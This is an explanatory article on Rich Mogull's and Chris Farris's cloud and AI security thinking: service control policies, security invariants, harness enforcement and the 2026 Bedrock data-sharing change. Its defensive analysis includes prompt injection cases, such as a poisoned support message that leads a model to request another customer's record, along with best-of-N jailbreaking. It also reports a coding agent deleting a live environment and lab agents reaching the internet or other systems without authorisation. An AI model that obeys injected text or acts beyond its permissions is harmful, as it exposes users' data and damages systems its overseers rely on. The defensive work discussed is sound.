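# Rich Mogull on securing AI systems in the public cloud

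## Rich Mogull and the cloud security ideas he starts from

Rich Mogull is a security analyst who has worked on public cloud computing since about 2009 and now applies the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI). He is Chief Analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and the founder of Securosis, a small research firm. His recent work covers fixed rules for AI systems, responsibility for models that a cloud provider hosts, and a maturity model for company security programmes. Most of it is based on views he formed about the cloud, many of which he had written down by 2024.

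Mogull came to the subject as an industry analyst. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's profile *Rich Mogull*, he worked as a network administrator and software developer before spending seven years at the research firm Gartner, where he was a research vice president on the security team. He then founded Securosis, whose blog dates from August 2006. One line of his research there became DisruptOps, a startup that automated cloud security work. FireMon, which sells firewall management software, bought DisruptOps and made him senior vice president of cloud security.

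Mogull has worked with CSA almost since it began. The Cloud Security Alliance (2009) listed him as one of two editors of an early version of its *Security Guidance*, the organisation's main reference text. *Security Guidance v4.0* (2017) lists him first among its lead authors, and he and Mike Rothman led version 5, which also appeared in Chinese as *云计算关键领域安全指南 v5* (2024). In *Why I'm Joining CSA* (2025), Mogull writes that he also built the training class for CSA's cloud security certificate and created its Cloud Security Maturity Model. He became Chief Analyst in October 2025, according to Martin's *From Cloud to AI* (2026).

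The Securosis blog identifies its authors by first name. "Rich" is Mogull, and "Chris" is Chris Farris, a cloud security consultant who gave talks with Mogull for some years before joining the firm (Rich and Chris, 2026, *Changes 2026*). Farris alone signed some of the most detailed technical posts.

### The control plane

A public cloud is computing capacity that a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google runs in its own data centres and rents to many customers over the internet. A customer requests a server, database or private network through the provider's management interface and gets it within minutes. These management interfaces make up the control plane. Identity and access management (IAM) controls who or what may take which actions on which resources, so in the cloud it provides much of the protection that locked doors and separate departments provide in a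 company's own data centre.

Mogull explained why this unsettles large companies in *A Renaissance Man in Cloud Security with Rich Mogull*, an episode of the podcast *Screaming in the Cloud* that he recorded while at FireMon. Companies built their controls around scarce resources. A developer had to ask one team for a server and another for a network, and either team could object. The cloud removed those checks, so a developer can now build a whole application without asking anyone. It also put every management interface in one place on the internet, protected by what he called "nothing more than a username and password". Building became decentralised, while the power to change or destroy what people had built became concentrated. He half-jokingly calls this his "Grand Unified Theory of Cloud Governance".

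Mogull extends the argument to AI workloads, which also mostly run in the cloud. *AI Invariants Part 1* (Chris and Rich, 2026) describes a model as a set of numerical weights fixed during training. Inference is running the model on an input. The software computes the probability of each possible next fragment of text, then randomly picks one based on those probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent is a model with tools, memory and a feedback loop, which lets it call other software, run code or read files to achieve a goal. An agent that works in a cloud account needs permissions there, as an employee does.

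### The waterline

Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud provider and the customer divide the work of securing a system. The division depends on what the customer rents. According to Microsoft's *What Does Shared Responsibility in the Cloud Mean?*, when a customer rents bare infrastructure, the provider secures the core and the customer still has to do most of what it did before.

In *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, Rich Mogull (2024) described a waterline dividing the provider's duty to make the service itself secure, below the line, from the customer's duty to configure and use it safely, above it. He trusted providers to do their part because a breach that reached all or most of a provider's customers would destroy confidence in the company and perhaps the company itself. This gives the provider a far stronger economic motive to be good at security than any one customer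 has. But Microsoft had recently suffered several incidents, and a US government review board had severely criticised it, so Mogull wondered whether a major provider would yet prove him wrong.

The incentive doesn't apply when a customer leaves a storage folder open to the public, because that harms the customer but doesn't threaten the provider's survival. Mogull addresses this with a second claim, that security and the effects of a breach are both "transitive". An application depends technically on the service beneath it, so it can only be as secure as that service. A customer's breach in turn affects the provider's reputation, because every headline about it also names the provider.

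His example was the data company Snowflake, which an intelligence firm had named as the source of recent breaches at Ticketmaster and Santander. Snowflake replied that the attackers had targeted customers with single-factor logins, such as a password with no second check. Mogull thought Snowflake had done nothing wrong but would be blamed anyway.

He went further on the earlier breach at Capital One, holding AWS partly responsible. As evidence, he cites AWS's later changes, including a safer way for virtual machines to collect their credentials and a setting that blocks public access to storage, which would have made Capital One's mistakes less likely or impossible. This argument relies on hindsight, as he partly concedes. In the same post, he clears every provider except Microsoft of wrongdoing, arguing that failures are hard to foresee and that extra security slows customers down. These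 positions are consistent only if a provider can contribute to a breach without being at fault for it, which seems to be his view.

From this he predicted that providers would ship safer defaults and charge less for security features. He also proposed judging providers by how long a customer can go, or how much data it can store, before the provider requires multi-factor authentication (MFA) for every administrator. He had been too optimistic on this subject before. At DisruptOps he assumed that providers would soon eliminate customers' misconfigurations, so the company passed up the chance to sell one of the first tools that scan for them, and such tools became a large market. His 2024 forecast has stronger grounds, because regulators and bad press put pressure on providers, but he is again predicting that providers will make their customers safer.

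### Governance as the cause

Mogull blames management for what goes wrong above the waterline. In *Enterprise Governance Is Failing Cloud Security*, Mogull (2024) asserts that nearly every cloud breach or security problem comes from "a governance failure, not a technology failure". By governance he means who decides, who is accountable for what, and which rules everyone has to follow.

He describes several kinds of company that get this wrong. In one, nobody may slow the developers down. The security team cannot install controls that prevent mistakes, so it scans for them afterwards and sends tickets that sit for days or weeks. Developers leave static credentials in many places, and these long-lived keys work for whoever holds them. Mogull cites an AWS figure that such credentials cause 66% of its customers' security incidents. Another company distrusts the cloud and applies data-centre procedures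 to it. It monitors the network closely but barely monitors IAM, and some teams eventually give up and go back to the data centre.

Some companies treat the cloud as one more data centre. They move old applications across unchanged, often to meet a lease deadline or use up a vendor's credits, and end up with systems that cost more and are less secure. Others expand to a second and third provider before they have a working security programme on the first, and almost never pay for an expert on each. Mogull believes almost no applications can truly run on any cloud. In the last group, executives are absent and decisions go to whoever is best at office politics.

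He says he can usually recognise these companies within the first five to ten minutes of a call. The signs include a security team that takes weeks to approve a permission change, a cloud policy one to three pages long, and many virtual firewalls that nobody has coordinated with the provider's controls.

Mogull draws these ideas from his work. He says he takes three to five advisory calls a week, mostly with large enterprises, and does several assessments and consulting engagements a year. Including training classes and webinars, he has contact with perhaps hundreds of organisations a year by his count. He calls this experience "a big dataset". It is broad, and the patterns he describes are specific enough for readers to check against their own employers. But it isn't a representative sample, because companies that call an adviser tend to have a problem already. He also doesn't report how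 many breaches had each cause.

The category of governance failure is also broad enough to include almost any customer mistake. An open storage folder is a technical error, but it also shows that nobody had set or enforced a rule about storage folders. "Nearly every" is best read as a judgement about where effort is most useful. Read that way, the claim is persuasive, because a team that sends tickets for the same mistake every week needs authority more than another scanner.

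Mogull estimated in 2024 that well over 90% of organisations ran something in the cloud but that at most about a quarter of all enterprise workloads had moved, so most companies still had time to fix their governance before most of their systems arrived. He pointed them to the governance chapter of *Security Guidance* version 5. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New Cloud Security Guidance from CSA* (2024) lists the chapter's contents as cloud governance, a governance hierarchy and key strategies. Mogull summarised it more bluntly as a clear organisational structure, executives willing to make decisions, approved control objectives, and people who know how the platforms work.

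### Three ways in

A month later, Rich Mogull (2024) turned to the technical causes of breaches in *And then a not-a-miracle occurs*. He had caught up on about a dozen reports one morning, and every breach began in one of three ways: exposed credentials, excessive privileges, or a public-facing system with a known vulnerability. A complicated series of steps followed in each case, and he thinks newcomers get lost in those steps and neglect the simple way the breach began.

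The dozen reports mixed accounts of real breaches with attack patterns that researchers had devised, so they are weak evidence of how often each cause occurs in practice. Mogull adds that the reports fall into the same categories every week, a claim that also rests on his experience. The causes are consistent with his claim about governance, because none of them is obscure and a company that leaves them in place for months has usually failed to make anyone responsible for fixing them.

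Mogull advised eliminating static credentials, turning on MFA and keeping vulnerable systems off the internet. He addresses excessive privileges, which those steps don't cover, with controls that cap what anyone can do, whatever a local administrator has granted. He gave a talk on two of these controls, *Permissions Boundaries and SCPs* (2024).

### From a business aim to an enforced rule

A large AWS customer normally spreads its work over many accounts and groups them into an organisation, which it runs from a single management account. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the other accounts, called member accounts, can do, but it doesn't grant permissions. An action goes through only if the SCP and the user's own permissions both allow it. According to AWS, the limit applies even to a member account's root user, a login that otherwise has full access to the account and that ordinary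 IAM policies cannot restrict.

That makes SCPs well suited to what AWS, Mogull and Farris call security invariants, plainly stated rules that the system enforces without exception. Farris and Mogull work through an example in which the business aim is to manage the company's network address ranges properly. Every virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's own network inside AWS, takes up a block of addresses, and two networks whose blocks overlap are awkward to connect. The rule is therefore "Only the network team can create VPCs". The next step is to choose the enforcement point, the place in the system where a forbidden action can be made to fail, which here is an SCP. The last step is to write the policy itself, a short structured text file that AWS reads. A policy modelled on the samples in *Defining Security Invariants* (Farris, 2025) would deny VPC-creation commands on every resource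 in the accounts it covers, unless the request comes from the network team's role. The policy identifies that role by its full name, which includes a path that AWS reserves for its central sign-in service.

If a developer with full administrator rights in a member account tries to create a new VPC, AWS refuses because the role making the request does not match the network team's, even though the developer's own permissions allow it. Only the sign-in service can create roles under the reserved path, so the developer cannot get around the restriction by creating a new role called "NetworkTeam".

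The policy written to enforce such a rule can differ from the rule itself. Farris gives the invariant that only the procurement team may buy software in the AWS Marketplace, but the sample policy beneath it also exempts the cloud engineering team. There may be a good reason for the exemption, but an auditor who read only the invariant would be wrong about who can buy software there.

Whether a rule can do without exceptions depends on its wording. Farris points out that a ban on attaching internet gateways would fail within weeks because some systems need one, but a rule that only the network team may attach them can last. Farris and Mogull allow no exceptions, even for a founder. Writing alone the year before, Farris was willing to consider a temporary exception while a team adjusts. He also advises searching the activity logs for anyone the rule would block and trying it on non-production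 accounts first.

### The account that SCPs do not reach

SCPs have one large gap, which AWS documents. They have no effect on users or roles in the management account, from which a company controls all its other accounts. AWS advises keeping that account nearly empty, and its *SEC03-BP05 Define permission guardrails for your organization* (2023) lists running workloads there as a common mistake. In *Implementing Security Invariants in an AWS Management Account*, Farris (2024) replies that many companies do it anyway, because AWS let them turn an account already full of live systems into the management account. He blames AWS for this and expects AWS to blame the customer, which is the same dispute over the waterline.

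His workaround uses permissions boundaries. A boundary also limits permissions without granting any, but it applies to one user or role at a time, and it does work in the management account. Farris wrote a single boundary of about 300 lines that covers every team's case. It lets only the cloud administrators take actions such as closing accounts or switching off audit logs. A small program attaches the boundary to each new user or role immediately and reattaches it if anyone removes it.

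Farris acknowledges that a new role exists briefly before the program attaches its boundary, and a determined attacker could use that gap to carry out some of the forbidden actions. The program also cannot change roles managed by AWS's central sign-in service, so administrators have to set boundaries on those separately. A stricter variant blocks the creation of any user or role without the boundary. This closes the gap but requires changing every deployment template that creates a user or role.

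## Security invariants for AI systems and where they can be enforced

An SCP is dependable because AWS checks every request against the same written policy and reaches the same answer each time. A model is not dependable in this way. In 2026, Farris and Mogull began "AI Invariants", a series of posts about how a company can still set firm rules for systems built around a model. In Part 1, published on 30 July, they argue that a company should enforce its rules in the ordinary software around the model because it cannot enforce them in the model. Part 2 covers the ways companies use AI and the threats that come with them. Parts 3 and 4, which Securosis dates to 3 October, cover the available enforcement points and begin to set out the rules.

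### How AI differs from the cloud

Part 1 lists three ways in which AI is harder to govern than the cloud. The list had appeared almost word for word in March in *AI Security Invariants*, where Farris and Septon (2026) first applied the idea of security invariants to AI. Ariel Septon works for the company Native. Mogull is not listed as an author of that post.

One difference is that AI outputs vary, even for identical prompts, and "safe" isn't always a yes-or-no property. AWS can check whether a request would create a VPC, but no comparable test settles whether a chatbot's remark about a customer's medication was safe. Chris and Rich don't think this makes firm rules impossible, because companies set such rules for people, who are also unpredictable. For example, a bank can't predict what each clerk will do, but it can make sure no clerk opens the vault alone.

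Data can also act as instructions. Ordinary software treats untrusted input as data, but Microsoft explains that AI systems take conversation and instruction in a single stream, so any text in that stream can work as a command. Images and audio can too. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a model's input, often inside a document, which the model then follows. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, gives attackers more places to put such text. Mogull has also described the problem in cloud terms, which Snyder, host of the podcast *Modern Cyber*, summarises in the notes to the episode *Rich Mogull of Cloud Security Alliance* as a collapse of the control plane and the data plane, which carries a system's ordinary content.

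AWS has had this problem in two of its own coding assistants, as its security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes. A developer could trigger an attack by having an assistant open a malicious file, because the assistants ran some commands, such as find, grep and echo, without asking a person first. In some cases, invisible characters disguised the commands.

The remaining difference is in the market. Cloud computing has settled on three to five large providers, each with a handful of enforcement points. AWS has SCPs and a few related policy types, and Google and Microsoft have equivalents. AI products come from hundreds of small startups, few of which have built the controls a customer would need. This difference may shrink as the market matures, but the other two come from how models work.

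Farris and Mogull conclude that cloud invariants mainly stop developers from misconfiguring things, while AI invariants also have to stop misbehaviour, because a correctly configured agent may still do something nobody intended or something an attacker asked for. Suppose a company has an agent tidy up old files. If someone gives it access to the payroll folder by mistake, that is a misconfiguration, and a rule that only payroll staff may open the folder prevents it. If the agent deletes a current contract from the folder it is supposed to tidy, that is misbehaviour. A rule that no agent may permanently delete a file prevents this whatever the reason, so the person writing the rule has to foresee only the action.

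### Why not the model

Part 1 then goes through the layers of an AI system's technology stack to find one where a rule can be enforced.

The model is at the centre and runs in the inference environment. It predicts text one fragment, or token, at a time. The choice of token is random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely ones. A customer can run this environment on its own processors, use the model developer's, or rent one from a third party such as a cloud provider. Farris and Mogull reject all three as places to enforce an invariant because "a non-deterministic process cannot be a control point".

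It is right to reject models as enforcement points, but randomness is only part of the reason. An operator can make a model's output nearly repeatable by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. The model would then follow or ignore a particular injected instruction consistently, but it still wouldn't be an enforcement point, because nobody could list in advance the wordings it would follow. An SCP can handle requests that nobody has tried before because it checks a few defined fields, such as the action and the role, and doesn't interpret free-form text.

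Chris and Rich also exclude classifiers as a place to enforce security invariants, arguing that they rely on a language model themselves. Classifiers are smaller models, or sometimes ordinary programs, that scan prompts and responses for malicious content or breaches of the provider's terms. They help stop advanced models from giving out instructions for nuclear weapons. NCC Group, a security consultancy, similarly considers "watchdog" models interesting as an extra layer but insufficient as a primary defence. A classifier that catches 99 attacks in 100 still prevents a great deal of harm, but an attacker who can try several hundred wordings will probably get one past it.

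### Why the harness

The harness is the software that turns a model into a usable product. It receives the user's request, adds the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, calls the model, runs any tools and returns the answer. Farris and Mogull choose it for enforcing invariants because it is "just standard software", which does the same thing each time.

The harness is also a useful place to enforce invariants, because a model cannot open a file or query a database by itself. The model produces text that names a tool and supplies the details, and the harness then either runs the tool or rejects the request. If a company programs the harness of its accounts agent to reject payments above $500, an injected instruction to pay $5,000 fails even if the model follows it.

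How well this works depends on the tool. Chris and Rich list seven kinds, including function calls, command execution, browser control, memory, RAG and messages to other agents. They also list the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A payment function has an amount field that the harness can compare with a limit. A command is harder to judge. The find command normally looks for files, but it has an option that runs another program on every file it finds, so a harness that approves it by name may approve much more than a search. The consequences of a browser click are even harder to determine from the click itself.

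A harness isn't entirely deterministic either. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* separates "computational" checks, such as software tests, from "inferential" ones, in which another model reviews the work and the results are less consistent. If a harness approves a payment because a second model judged it reasonable, the company is still relying on a model. The case for the harness therefore covers only its ordinary code.

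That code can also be consistently wrong. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports a flaw in the software that runs beneath Amazon Q Developer's coding plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically, even if the model worked correctly. Engineers can at least test and repair a deterministic check, and AWS fixed this one in a later version.

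### Three kinds of rule

In the March post, Farris and Septon sort AI invariants by who enforces them. Cloud-provider invariants use controls the provider already offers. One of their examples requires all inference to take place inside the European Union. A company can enforce this by blocking the service in every region outside the EU, much as it would with an ordinary cloud invariant.

The developers who build each AI tool are responsible for application rules. The main rule is that when AI reaches company data through RAG or MCP, it must use the authorisation level of the person asking. An employee who can't open the salary file then can't get its contents from the company chatbot either. A central team can apply an SCP to the whole company at once, but every development team has to build this rule into its own tools, so one careless team can leave a gap.

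Model-enforced rules rely on prompts and on guardrails, the filters that providers supply for a model's inputs and outputs. One such rule is that a company's AI must not disparage competitors. The authors concede that for these rules, "will always hold true" becomes a matter of probability. A company can guarantee that a guardrail is switched on, and can even verify an SCP mathematically, but it can't guarantee what the model will say.

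Under the definition Farris uses in both posts, a rule that holds only most of the time isn't an invariant. Farris is stricter in the July post, denying that a classifier can count as one. Another March example, the rule that a company's AI must not injure anyone, shows why the stricter version is more useful. The rule appears under both the application and the model headings. For the model, it is a request for good behaviour, but for the application, it means never connecting the AI to a system on which lives depend, which a developer can check.

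### An injected instruction meets a permission check

To illustrate the rule about the user's authorisation, suppose a shop runs a support agent, and a customer called Anna signs in to ask why her refund is late. The sign-in service gives the harness a token that identifies her. The harness keeps the token out of the prompt, so the model never receives it.

The harness searches past support messages and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. One of them, written by an attacker, contains a complaint about refunds followed by an instruction to retrieve the record of customer 2002 and include it in the reply. The model follows the instruction and outputs a call to the customer-record tool with the number 2002. The harness forwards the call to the data service with Anna's token. The data service checks Anna's permissions and refuses the request because she may not read record 2002.

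The other customer's data is still safe even though the attack fully succeeded against the model, and it would stay safe if the model made the same request a thousand times. If the developers had instead given the support agent one account that can read every customer's record, which is easier to build, the data service would treat the request as permitted and return the record.

In this example, the data service refuses the request. The harness only has to attach the right token, but a bug that attached the previous customer's token would still defeat the rule.

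The rule doesn't protect data that Anna is allowed to see. The hidden message could instruct the model to fetch her address and order history and send them to an outside website, and the data service would return them because the request is valid. It could also instruct the agent to cancel her order. *Agentic AI and Security* discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak its user's data without breaking any access rule. The shop would need another rule, for instance that the support agent can't contact any address outside the shop's systems.

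The protection also weakens as the user's access grows. If the user is a support manager who may open every customer's record, the same injected instruction succeeds. Joseph Carson, an executive at the identity-security company Segura, would not let agents use people's access at all. According to Snyder, in *Modern Cyber with Jeremy Snyder*, Carson argues that agents should use temporary keys issued for each job, which also makes it clear who did what. A company can combine the two approaches by giving an agent its own short-lived identity and still limiting it to what both the user and the task require. The manager's agent could then open only the record the manager is working on.

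### The outage that Mogull blames on excess privilege

Mogull discussed a real case of excessive access on *Modern Cyber*. According to Snyder's notes, he analysed an "AWS Amazon Q outage" to show how too much automation and too many privileges can lead an agent to tear down an environment while the human meant to supervise it "goes for coffee".

The description fits a December 2025 incident that most reports attribute to Kiro, the other AWS coding assistant. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, based on reporting by the *Financial Times*, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The name in the podcast notes may come from the *Financial Times* article, which mentioned both Kiro and Amazon Q Developer and reported at least two outages, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding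 tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It attributes the December event to user error, a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

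In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into a release of the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor. The incident caused no outage, and according to AWS (2025), a syntax error stopped the code from running. Amazon's shopping site had outages in early 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that AWS was not involved and that, according to Amazon, only one of the incidents under review was related to AI.

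The podcast notes call the outage "catastrophic", which is too strong for a fault in one billing tool in one region. Mogull and Amazon largely agree on the cause, though. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon presents this as a reason not to blame AI, but it is also a good reason to fix permissions before giving them to an agent.

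The incident is a difficult case for the rule in the March post, which requires an agent to use its user's authorisation level. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes Kiro as working with the engineer's own permissions and without a second person's approval. That arrangement satisfies the rule, yet the environment still went down. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live (production) systems. This is closer to the control that was needed, which is a limit on the destructive action itself, whoever or whatever attempts it.

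### Whether the harness is far enough out

In *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, NVIDIA's safety and security teams agree that the harness is "the natural control point" for steering an agent, but they class it with the model as something that shapes what the agent is likely to do. They argue that final authority belongs instead to the environment in which the agent runs, because it holds the identities and credentials and checks every action against policy.

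NVIDIA's best argument is that some harnesses let users replace core behaviour with plugins, and a layer designed to be modified can't reliably prevent its own modification. NVIDIA therefore wants the boundary in place before the agent starts, with the harness, its plugins and its tools all running inside it. If the harness only offers a secure environment as one more tool, the agent may never use it.

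This exposes a gap in Chris and Rich's reasoning. By their own definition, nobody can bypass an invariant. They show that the harness is deterministic, which is necessary but not sufficient if an agent can edit the harness or go around it. Whether an agent can do so depends on the product. Anna's support agent can only send requests to a harness on the shop's servers and cannot change the harness. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may be able to run any command the developer can. It could edit the harness's settings file, or skip the harness's database tool and connect to the database directly with a password it found on the disk.

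The disagreement is narrower in practice than it sounds, because Farris and Mogull treat networks, computing and access control as familiar parts of the stack, and the rule about the user's authorisation already leaves the decision to the data service. But for agents that run code, NVIDIA's position is safer. The harness can attach the right identity and reject obvious mistakes, while something the agent cannot alter makes the final decision.

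NVIDIA has a commercial interest here because it develops OpenShell, a product for that outer layer. It also admits that policy enforced by infrastructure can still be wrong. In the December outage, for example, if the role allowed the deletion, a perfectly reliable outer layer would have allowed it too.

### Whether better models would make this unnecessary

Some people in the security industry think many of these products are a bad investment. Developers release new models every six to twelve months, and each may remove weaknesses that a startup was built to patch. These skeptics expect models to learn to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted documents, and they think companies that restrict what an agent can see will just make it less useful.

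The argument is strong against products that filter text for known attacks, which Farris and Mogull don't accept as enforcement points anyway, but much weaker against permission checks. If a future model follows only one injected instruction in 10,000, an attacker who sends it 100,000 messages can still expect about ten successes, and a bank or hospital may not be able to accept even one. Companies also restrict what their most trusted employees can do, and they don't expect to lift those restrictions when they hire better employees.

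More capable models can make firm limits more important. NVIDIA points to reports from the summer of 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries. Some reached the open internet from a laboratory environment or gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. These agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the reports are poor evidence of how often ordinary products would do the same, but they show that an agent good at solving problems can find routes its designers didn't anticipate.

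The complaint about usefulness is stronger. An agent that can't read the relevant files can't do the work, and no security team can write a separate rule for every situation. Giving the agent its user's permissions avoids much of this problem, because the agent can see whatever its user can. But it doesn't prevent attacks that stay within those permissions. A fraudster could persuade an AI finance assistant to draft a memo stating that the finance director approved a payment by phone, and to file it in a folder that the payments team trusts. The assistant may be allowed to do both, and even a better model might not notice the fraud, because the memo looks like ordinary work. The company then has to rely on a rule for the payments team, such as calling the director before sending the money.

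## Shared responsibility when a cloud provider hosts the model

Permission checks on an agent's actions don't limit who can read the text that passes through its model. A prompt may contain customer records, contracts or source code, and it goes to whoever runs the model. Regulated companies often use Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models made by Anthropic and other developers, because they trust AWS with that text and don't want the model's developer to see it. In June 2026 AWS added two models to Bedrock that customers could use only if they agreed to share the text with Anthropic.

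### What changed in June 2026

AWS promises in its *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* that users' inputs and model outputs "are not shared with any model providers". A company could therefore use Anthropic's Claude models without Anthropic seeing its prompts. This promise got Bedrock through procurement, legal review and security questionnaires, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

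On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 was only for vetted customers. AWS offered both on Bedrock the same day. To use either, a customer had to change a new setting, the data retention mode, to `provider_data_share`. According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, these models accepted no other mode. AWS would then share the customer's prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which required that they be kept for 30 days and be available for possible human review.

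AWS warned customers near the end of its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But a shorter launch notice from AWS (2026) said that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS", which would have misled anyone who read only the notice.

Nothing changed for older models, or for customers who left the setting alone. New accounts start on `inherit`, which applies the model's own default, and accounts left on `inherit` could not call Fable 5. Text could reach Anthropic only after someone switched sharing on.

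### Farris's complaints

That week Securosis published an angry response, *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*. InfoQ names Chris Farris as its author, so it is evidence of his views, not Mogull's. Farris accepts that the customer is responsible for the setting and that the requirement came from Anthropic. He mostly objects to how AWS introduced it.

AWS released the setting without warning at the same time as the models, so security teams learned of it when their developers did. Farris argues that AWS could have released the controls earlier to let customers prepare. This is his best point, because a general retention setting would have revealed nothing about an unannounced model.

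The switch also applied to the whole account. If one developer turned it on to try Fable 5, every other application in the account that called Fable 5 would share its data too. Calls to older models kept their old terms, and AWS let customers limit sharing to a single project, but the launch post gave only the account-wide command.

Existing monitoring could miss the change. The command in the launch post went to a newer Bedrock endpoint called Mantle. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records Mantle events under a different source name from other Bedrock events, so a detector that watched only for the usual name would miss them. AWS's list of logged Mantle events also left out the account-wide call, so Securosis advised customers to check whether the call appeared in their logs.

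Finally, the launch post included commands for turning sharing on but no policy for blocking it. AWS added a suitable SCP to a subsection of its documentation within days, but didn't announce it. Farris wrote that "the guardrail didn't even get a footnote". When AWS updated the post on 9 and 10 June, it added more ways to turn sharing on but still didn't mention the SCP. The delay was short, but developers are most eager to try a new model in its first few days.

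Mogull's 2024 model puts the retention setting above the waterline, so the customer is responsible for it. But by his reasoning about the Capital One breach, AWS would share the blame if a developer had switched sharing on before the company had any documented way to forbid it. His model has only two parties, while this case also involves Anthropic, which set the condition. AWS built the switch, and the customer could only accept the terms or do without the AI model.

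Mogull and Farris had discussed the strain on this division of duties a year earlier in *The Coming Cloudpocolypse* (2025), a talk at the RSAC security conference. The abstract lists smarter attackers, stronger competition, wider adoption and government attention as the forces upending that division. They expected cloud providers to "grudgingly evolve". Competition can also make providers less careful. Farris thinks AWS rushed the Bedrock launch so that it wouldn't look left behind.

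### How the protective policy works

The SCP that Farris recommends has two deny statements. One covers the calls to the Mantle endpoint that set an account's mode, create a project or update a project. The other covers the account-wide call through Bedrock's ordinary management interface. The SCP has to cover projects because a project's mode overrides the account's, so an account set to `none` could still contain a project that shares its data.

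Both statements check whether the mode in the request is anything other than `none`. Suppose a developer with full administrator rights in a member account runs the command from AWS's launch post. AWS finds the call on the policy's list and refuses it because `provider_data_share` isn't `none`, so the account's setting doesn't change. If the developer calls Fable 5 anyway, Bedrock rejects that request too, because the account isn't set to the mode the model requires.

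The account-wide call through the management interface must name a mode, because AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention* lists it as a required field. A request to create a project may be able to omit the mode, but AWS's page on data retention doesn't cover this case. AWS should refuse such a request, because a "not equals" condition in its policy language generally counts as met when the value is missing. If Bedrock fills in `inherit` instead, AWS should still refuse the request, since `inherit` isn't `none`. The policy therefore errs on the side of safety, but it may break scripts that create projects without specifying retention.

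A larger limitation is that the policy blocks changes to the setting but doesn't change the setting itself. An account that nobody has configured stays on `inherit` and follows each model's default, and some defaults let AWS keep data. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, for example, AWS keeps any traffic its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it describes a nearly identical policy as "ensuring no inference data is ever retained".

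A company that wants zero retention has to set `none` itself and accept that Bedrock will block any model that requires retention. One method in AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock zero data retention across all accounts in your organization* is a script that changes the setting in each account in turn. The script also has to cover every AWS region, because the setting applies to one region at a time. InfoQ advised teams that had already switched sharing on to restore zero retention by deploying Farris's policy, but the policy alone would not have switched sharing off.

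### Where the data is stored and who can read it

AWS told customers that their data would leave its boundary. Anthropic told them that for Bedrock, "retained data stays in AWS", a line still in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Farris offered a possible explanation in which both statements are true: AWS stores the text, and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers access it there. A reviewer in San Francisco could then read a Swedish company's prompts stored in a Stockholm data centre, which would satisfy a rule about where data is stored but break a rule about who may see it. Farris complained that neither company had given a clear written answer.

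He considers access the more serious problem. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, another company handling personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer would have to amend its data protection agreements, update its records and reconsider its legal basis for each use of the models. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the new terms a "deal breaker". Another commenter, who worked with health data, asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a supplier handles patient records. These are only individual comments, but they come from the kinds of customer that had the most reason to choose Bedrock.

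Farris also raises the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. This matters less than he suggests, because AWS is also American and was always subject to it. Under the new terms, however, a second company could receive such a demand, and there would be up to 30 days of text to hand over where previously there was none.

Anthropic keeps the text because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. AWS gave the same reason in its launch post and made clear that the requirement was Anthropic's. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them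 through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system flags one, and a log the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

This is a good reason to keep prompts for a while but a weaker reason to let Anthropic read them, because AWS could look for the same patterns. AWS took over that work within three months.

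### The terms since June

Customers had the models for three days before AWS withdrew them on 12 June at Anthropic's request. InfoQ reports that Anthropic cited a US government export-control directive. When Fable 5 was about to return, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* about stronger guardrails against misuse but didn't mention retention.

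The terms had changed by 1 September, when AWS (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.1. Customers now had to choose a new mode, `aws_review`, in which AWS keeps prompts and outputs inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, AWS staff do any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the text. AWS's documentation from late November applies these terms to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

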